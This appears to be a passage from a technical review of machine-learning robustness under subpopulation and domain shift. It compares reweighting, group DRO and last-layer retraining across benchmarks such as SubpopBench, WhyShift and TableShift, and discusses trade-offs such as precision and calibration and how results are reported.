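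The model with the best worst-group accuracy may be worse in other ways, most obviously in average accuracy. On Joshi and colleagues' four-class scene dataset, ERM had 29.3% worst-group accuracy and 96.0% average accuracy. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy to 79.1%. If the target had the same mix of groups as the source, ERM would be the better choice by average accuracy. Across datasets, Joshi and colleagues found that this trade-off was stronger with more classes.

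A second cost is precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are ill:

| Model | Ill patients found | False alarms | Worst-class accuracy | Precision for illness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 300 | 95 | 60% | 76% | 97.1% |
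| After retraining | 425 | 760 | 85% | 36% | 91.7% |

The retrained model detects 125 more ill patients but also raises 665 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm of a missed case and the cost of a follow-up test, and neither accuracy figure includes these.

Worst-group accuracy also does not measure calibration. If training gives ill and healthy patients equal total weight, the model learns probabilities for a population in which half the patients are ill. When only 5% are ill, its odds of illness are 19 times too high, so a predicted probability of 90% should be about 32%. Recalibrating on data with the natural proportions corrects this if the target population has the same proportions.

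A practitioner can handle these trade-offs by setting minimum values for average accuracy and precision before the search, then choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy among those that meet them.

### Reporting the choice

Readers can judge a worst-group result only if they know which labels the researchers used and for what. Wang and colleagues' main table separates methods that use no group labels, methods that use them only for selection, and methods that also use them for fitting. On average over three datasets, XRM with group DRO reached 83.1% with no group labels, while the best method that used them only for selection reached 82.1%. ProME reached 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. The figures for the earlier methods come from their own papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of that gap.

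The number of settings and random seeds tried also matters. Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and reran the best one with three seeds. Some methods need more than three runs. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs. The standard error of the mean was therefore about 3.4 points, too large to establish a two-point improvement.

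Repeating the training doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small test group, so a report should also give the worst group's size and a confidence interval for its accuracy. If a model is right on 44 of 50 examples, its accuracy is 88%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 94%. With 440 of 500, the accuracy is the same, but the interval is 85% to 91%. The uncertainty is especially large in NICO++, a SubpopBench dataset for which Yang and colleagues used 25 validation images and 50 test images for each combination of class and setting. A single image changes a group's validation accuracy by 4 points. With 60 classes and six settings, the lowest of several hundred of these accuracies will tend to be below the true accuracy of the worst group.

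## When out-of-domain error falls and when it does not

A retrained model can do well on every validation rule and still fail in deployment. Papers that introduce a method usually test it on a few datasets chosen to suit it. Larger comparisons, which run many methods on many datasets under the same rules, show more mixed results. Retraining often helps a group that is rare in the training data, but seldom lowers error in a domain that is absent from the training data.

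### Results by type of shift

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to find out which kinds of subpopulation shift existing methods can handle. They distinguish four:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute, such as the background, predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training, whatever the label.
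- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** some values of an attribute occur only in the test data.

They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their main results are for a practitioner who has no group labels and selects models by worst-class accuracy. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so "group DRO" in the next table minimizes the loss on the worst class. The table gives worst-group accuracies, and its last column is for class-balanced last-layer retraining.

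| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM | Group DRO | Resampling | DFR | Class-balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Both imbalances | 41.7% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 80.2% | 83.4% |
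| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (new kinds of animal) | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 31.1% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | | 59.9% | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

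The gains are large where the data have a spurious correlation or class imbalance. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where attribute imbalance is the only shift, no method in the table beats ERM by more than 0.4 points.

The gains are uneven across datasets. Group DRO is 4.6 points better than ERM on average, but 2.8 of those points come from CheXpert alone.

Yang and colleagues conclude that there has been no progress on groups absent from training, although several methods gain three to five points on Living17 in their own results. Gains of that size may mean little on this dataset, because something other than the choice of method changes the results far more. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reprints their ERM results for eight other datasets unchanged but gives 48.0% for ERM on Living17, 20 points above the figure in the table.

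#### Features or final layer

To see why the gains depend on the type of shift, Yang and colleagues split each network into the part that computes the embedding and the final classifier. They trained each part either in the ordinary way or with balanced data, then averaged the results across datasets with the same type of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

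| Type of shift | Balanced data for the embedding | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With a spurious correlation or a class imbalance, the ordinary embedding is evidently good enough, and the errors come from how the classifier uses it. That explains why the methods that retrain only the last layer have the highest averages in SubpopBench. With attribute imbalance, a new classifier has no effect, and only a better embedding helps a little. When the group is absent from training, balancing either the embedding or the classifier is slightly worse than leaving it alone.

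### New states, schools and hospitals

SubpopBench contains no tables, where conditional shift is more common. Two other benchmarks fill that gap.

#### WhyShift

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 methods on five datasets about income, health insurance, house moves, taxi rides and traffic accidents, training more than 86,000 configurations. The methods were three simple learners, three kinds of tree ensemble, five versions of DRO, six ways of rebalancing the data and five methods for fairness between groups. The main comparison uses each method's most accurate configuration on source validation data.

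They used DISDE to measure how much of each drop in accuracy came from conditional shift, and found that it was usually the main cause. The published paper's introduction puts the share at 80% of 169 source-target pairs. In its detailed results, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper describes the 169 pairs both as all the pairs in the main settings and as only those with a drop of more than 8 points. The first description is probably right, because the numbers of target states, cities and years add up to exactly 169, but this leaves the number of large drops unclear.

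The next table covers the seven cases that the researchers examined most closely. The drop is for the best XGBoost model (a tree ensemble). The fourth column shows the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all the trained models, that source accuracy explains.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to conditional shift | Explained by source accuracy | DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
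| Taxi ride time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 51% | Yes |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% | No |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 37% | Yes |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 38% | No |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% | No |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% | No |
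| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% | Yes |

DRO did well in three cases and badly in four, with no obvious pattern. The three successes include a pure conditional shift and a pure covariate shift, so a practitioner who knew the type of shift would still not have known whether to use DRO. DRO was also very sensitive to its settings.

The rebalancing methods, including JTT, used XGBoost as their base learner and showed no clear improvement over it. Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. They probably did well on the target only because they fit the source better.

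This comparison mixes the effect of the training objective with that of the learner, because DRO used a neural network while the rebalancing methods used XGBoost. Wang, Liu and colleagues examined this problem in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study with eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. They again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. DRO's performance depended more on the choice of learner and the way of selecting settings than on the set of distributions it trained against or the size of that set.

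#### TableShift

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In each task, the test data come from a domain absent from the training data, such as new schools, another region or patients with a different type of insurance. They tuned each method with 100 trials and chose models by accuracy on the training domains.

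The accuracy of a well-tuned tree ensemble fell on the new domain in every task, by 1.3 points (predicting income in a new region) to 34.5 points (predicting whether a pupil at a new school answers the next question correctly). No other method consistently beat the tree ensembles on the new domains.

On the ten tasks with several training domains, methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps between old and new domains, but only because they did worse on the old domains. They did no better on the new ones. Suppose an ordinary model is 85% accurate in familiar hospitals and 78% accurate in a new one, while a robust model is 81% and 78% accurate. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 3, although accuracy in the new hospital is the same. Reporting only the gap can therefore make a method look helpful when it has not improved accuracy on new domains.

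In TableShift, accuracy on the old and new domains had a correlation of 0.81 across all methods and tasks, so improving a model in general was a reasonable way to improve it on the new domain. In WhyShift, accuracy on the old domain sometimes explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on the new one. The results differ because TableShift's correlation covers many tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy in both domains, whereas WhyShift compares models on a single task, as a practitioner does when choosing between them.

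The studies also seem to disagree about causes. In TableShift, the gap grew with the change in label proportions (a correlation of 0.71) and had no clear relation to conditional shift. But a conditional shift can change the label proportions. In the readmission example, a home-care programme cuts the readmission rate in region B from 80% to 40%. Half the patients are in B, so the overall rate falls by 20 points even though the mix of patients stays the same. Methods that assume label shift would then correct for the wrong kind of shift. In TableShift, such methods did not close the gap and often lowered accuracy in both domains. Gardner and colleagues suspect that covariate shift explains much of what label proportions do not, but they call this finding exploratory.

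#### WILDS

Koh and colleagues reported a similar pattern when they introduced WILDS. They compared ERM with group DRO and with two methods that look for features common to all the training domains. On new domains, such as images from new hospitals or new camera traps, these methods generally did no better than ERM and sometimes did much worse. They helped on CivilComments, where the test groups also occur in training. The comparison covered only four methods, far fewer than SubpopBench, but it included more kinds of real domain change.

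### Large pretrained models

Most of these comparisons used networks of modest size, so the problem might not persist in larger pretrained models. Pretraining does help. When Yang and colleagues pretrained image networks on three datasets of increasing size and variety, worst-group accuracy rose considerably with each step. A network pretrained on larger and more varied data is more likely to have features for a rare group before any reweighting.

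Reweighting and related methods can still help. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts the image-text model CLIP without group labels. With CLIP's smaller image network, it trains only 4,096 of about 25.6 million parameters. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift was 7.4 to 17.4 points higher than that of the best earlier method of this kind. With a larger version of CLIP, its average accuracy was 1.8 points lower than that of ERM.

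In these three datasets, every test group also occurs in training, so the results concern known weak groups, not new domains. The same seems to be true of much recent work on pretrained models. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, adapts TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables, and compares its method with 30 others by mean and worst accuracy over groups defined by particular attributes. A higher score on these measures suggests that a model would work better for a hospital's own minority patients, but it doesn't show how well the model would work at another hospital.

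### Why reweighting works when it does

Yang and colleagues offer a formula that helps to explain these results. They split an input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes, such as the background. The probability of a label is then a product of three factors:

P(label | input) = (evidence from the core features) × (evidence from the attributes) × (how common the label is).

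The Waterbirds training set has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and a land background is 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. For a waterbird on land, these two factors together favour "landbird" by 62 to 1, the ratio of the 3,498 landbirds on land to the 56 waterbirds on land. A model with accurate probabilities for the training set will therefore answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the four groups have equal weight, both factors equal 1, and even slight evidence from the bird's appearance is enough to decide the answer.

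Reweighting removes the influence of the last two factors but depends on the first. It should therefore work if the hard group is present in the training data, its labels mean the same thing in the target domain, and the network has learned the features needed to classify it.

#### When the hard group is missing or has changed

If the training set contains no waterbirds on land, the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on land is 3,498 to 0, and no weight can correct it. A model might still generalize from waterbirds on water, but reweighting doesn't encourage this.

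In BREEDS, where the test breeds are missing from training, Santurkar and colleagues tried to make the network rely on different features. Their methods included adding noise to the images, erasing parts of them, and training on images altered to mislead the network (adversarial training). None raised the share of accuracy kept under the shift by more than a few percentage points. These methods had a better chance of working than reweighting, because they change the inputs and not just their frequency. In the poverty-mapping experiment, by contrast, new labels cut the error on four countries missing from training by 12%.

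A group can also be present in name while its members change. Group DRO assumes that the waterbirds on land in the training set are a fair sample of those in the target. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2025 by altering the smallest group in three datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing.
- In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing.
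- In a set of coloured digits, the test images of the minority group are rotated by 90 degrees.

They also propose a method for this problem, which extends group DRO with a second level of uncertainty, inside each group. They call the resulting collection of possible targets a hierarchical ambiguity set. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of a training image from some group g.
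2. Move the embedding in the direction that raises the loss, but by no more than ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and ε is a setting.
3. Increase the group's weight according to the loss at the new position, as in group DRO.
4. Update the network to lower that weighted loss.

Small groups get more room, as in the small-group adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues. The embeddings of the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Moving the embeddings also accounts for images unlike any in the training set, which reweighting existing images cannot do.

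The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original data, then on the altered data. All the methods use group labels. LISA trains on blends of images, and PDE starts with a balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% / 65.9% | 90.6% / 91.7% | 89.3% / 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% / 42.9% | 89.2% / 79.1% | 89.3% / 60.6% |
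| DFR (on training data) | 59.8% / 28.0% | 90.2% / 89.2% | 80.7% / 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% / 65.3% | 90.3% / 84.4% | 91.0% / 56.3% |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | 73.6% / 71.8% | 90.8% / 93.7% | 90.4% / 72.1% |

On CelebA, a shift involving glasses lowered the four earlier methods' accuracy on blond men by 29 to 35 points. Average accuracy barely changed, because blond men are about 1% of the data. For group DRO, it fell from 92.6% to 92.4%. The hierarchical method's accuracy on blond men fell by 18 points, which is a smaller drop but still a large one.

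On Waterbirds, group DRO scored higher on the altered data than on the original, so Jo and colleagues' claim that existing methods consistently fail under such shifts is too strong for this dataset. They trace the higher score to three species with wrong labels in the original dataset. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original groups, so its loss under the shift was 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the hierarchical method.

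The results for the altered data also omit ordinary training (ERM), so they don't show whether the earlier methods lost all or only part of their advantage over it. Some of the averages are imprecise. PDE's score on the altered CelebA had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs.

#### When the labels mean something else

Reweighting does not change the labels. In the readmission example, predicting readmission for everyone in region B gives 20% error in the source and 60% in the target, while predicting no readmission gives 80% and 40%. Giving region B ten times the weight only makes the model more certain to predict readmission, which is the worse prediction in the target. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that under a conditional shift, a model may have to get worse in one population to get better in another, so there may be no single model that is robust in both.

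A hidden variable can make a method learn a relation that is wrong in every environment. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates several environments in which an outcome Y depends on a recorded variable X and an unrecorded one. Y rises with X within each environment, but the unrecorded variable differs so much between environments that Y falls as X rises when the data are pooled.

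Suppose there are three states in which X averages 0, 5 and 10, and Y averages 0, −10 and −20. Within each state, Y is higher by 1 for each increase of 1 in X, but a single line that fits all three states must slope downwards. Reweighting the states doesn't help, because a line with a slope of 1 that passes through one state's averages misses the next state's average Y by 15.

In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, ERM, group DRO and two methods that look for relations common to all environments learned the wrong slope. A model recovered the right slope when it was also given summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean, which in effect identified the state a person lived in. Adding a variable related to the hidden one improved predictions further. The simulation is deliberately extreme, with environments far apart, but the same remedy worked in WhyShift, where adding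 English proficiency removed most of the drop between California and Puerto Rico.

Popular benchmarks may have hidden this difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five common tabular datasets, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured relative regret,

(error of the source model on the target) / (lowest error that a model of the same kind can reach there) − 1.

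If the source model has an error of 30% on the target and a model fitted to the target would have an error of 20%, the relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, which suggests that nearly the same rule works for both the source and the target. Success on such data is weak evidence that a method would also succeed when a model is moved from New York to Bogotá.

#### When the network lacks the features

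Reweighting the final layer can't help if the embedding hardly separates the classes. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analyse a simple model in which this limit has an exact value. Their embedding has one part for the true feature and one for the shortcut, and each part follows a normal distribution whose centre depends on the feature's value. With a single number for the true feature, centred at +μ or −μ with standard deviation σ, its separability is

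m = μ²/σ².

When the four groups are equally common, the best linear classifier ignores the shortcut, and its accuracy in every group is Φ(√m), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 92.1% for m = 2 and 69.1% for m = 0.25. No choice of group weights can raise worst-group accuracy above this limit. Raising the limit requires a better embedding, which increases m.

In BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues took networks trained on real images of the source breeds and refitted only the last layer on labelled images of the target breeds. Accuracy on the target rose significantly, so the networks had already learned much of what they needed. But it stayed clearly below that of networks trained on the target from the start. The remaining difference must come from the embedding, since the new last layer was fitted with the correct labels for the target breeds.

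Training the embedding differently also helped. On Living17, adversarial training alone gained little, but refitting the last layer of the adversarially trained networks brought target accuracy almost back to the original accuracy on the source. Better features and a better final layer can thus each help little when tested alone. This explanation also fits the SubpopBench result for attribute imbalance, where a balanced classifier gained nothing and a balanced embedding gained 1.1.

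### The case for reweighting

The large comparisons may understate how well reweighting works, because they often run it without suitable groups. In the main results of SubpopBench, group DRO balances classes because it has no group labels. When Yang and colleagues supplied group labels for the training data, group DRO improved greatly. In WhyShift, the methods that need groups always used sex or the hour of the day, whatever had caused the drop in performance. Alloula and colleagues found that reweighting by groups unrelated to the cause does not help, so WhyShift's result may reflect the choice of groups as much as the method.

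This reply is strong when the aim is to help known groups. A rise in worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, as on CheXpert, is useful even if the model does no better at another hospital. Group DRO is designed for new mixtures of known groups, so it would be odd to call it a failure for not also handling new groups or new meanings of the label.

The reply is weaker for new domains. In TableShift, group DRO trained with the true domain labels and still did not consistently beat tree ensembles on the new domain. Gardner and colleagues note that combining objectives like group DRO with better learners might change this result, though their first attempts did not.

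Reweighting does not seem to need exact balance, which matters because nobody can balance the groups exactly without knowing them exactly. Pan and colleagues calculated accuracy on balanced test data for 117,649 training mixtures, with a separability of 2 for both the true feature and the shortcut. Perfect balance gave 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%, though many of that tenth were far from balanced. When one group is hard to sample, a practitioner may therefore do nearly as well by changing the proportions of the others. Their formula also gives the change in proportions that raises accuracy fastest from any starting point, and that change often does not lead towards equal groups.
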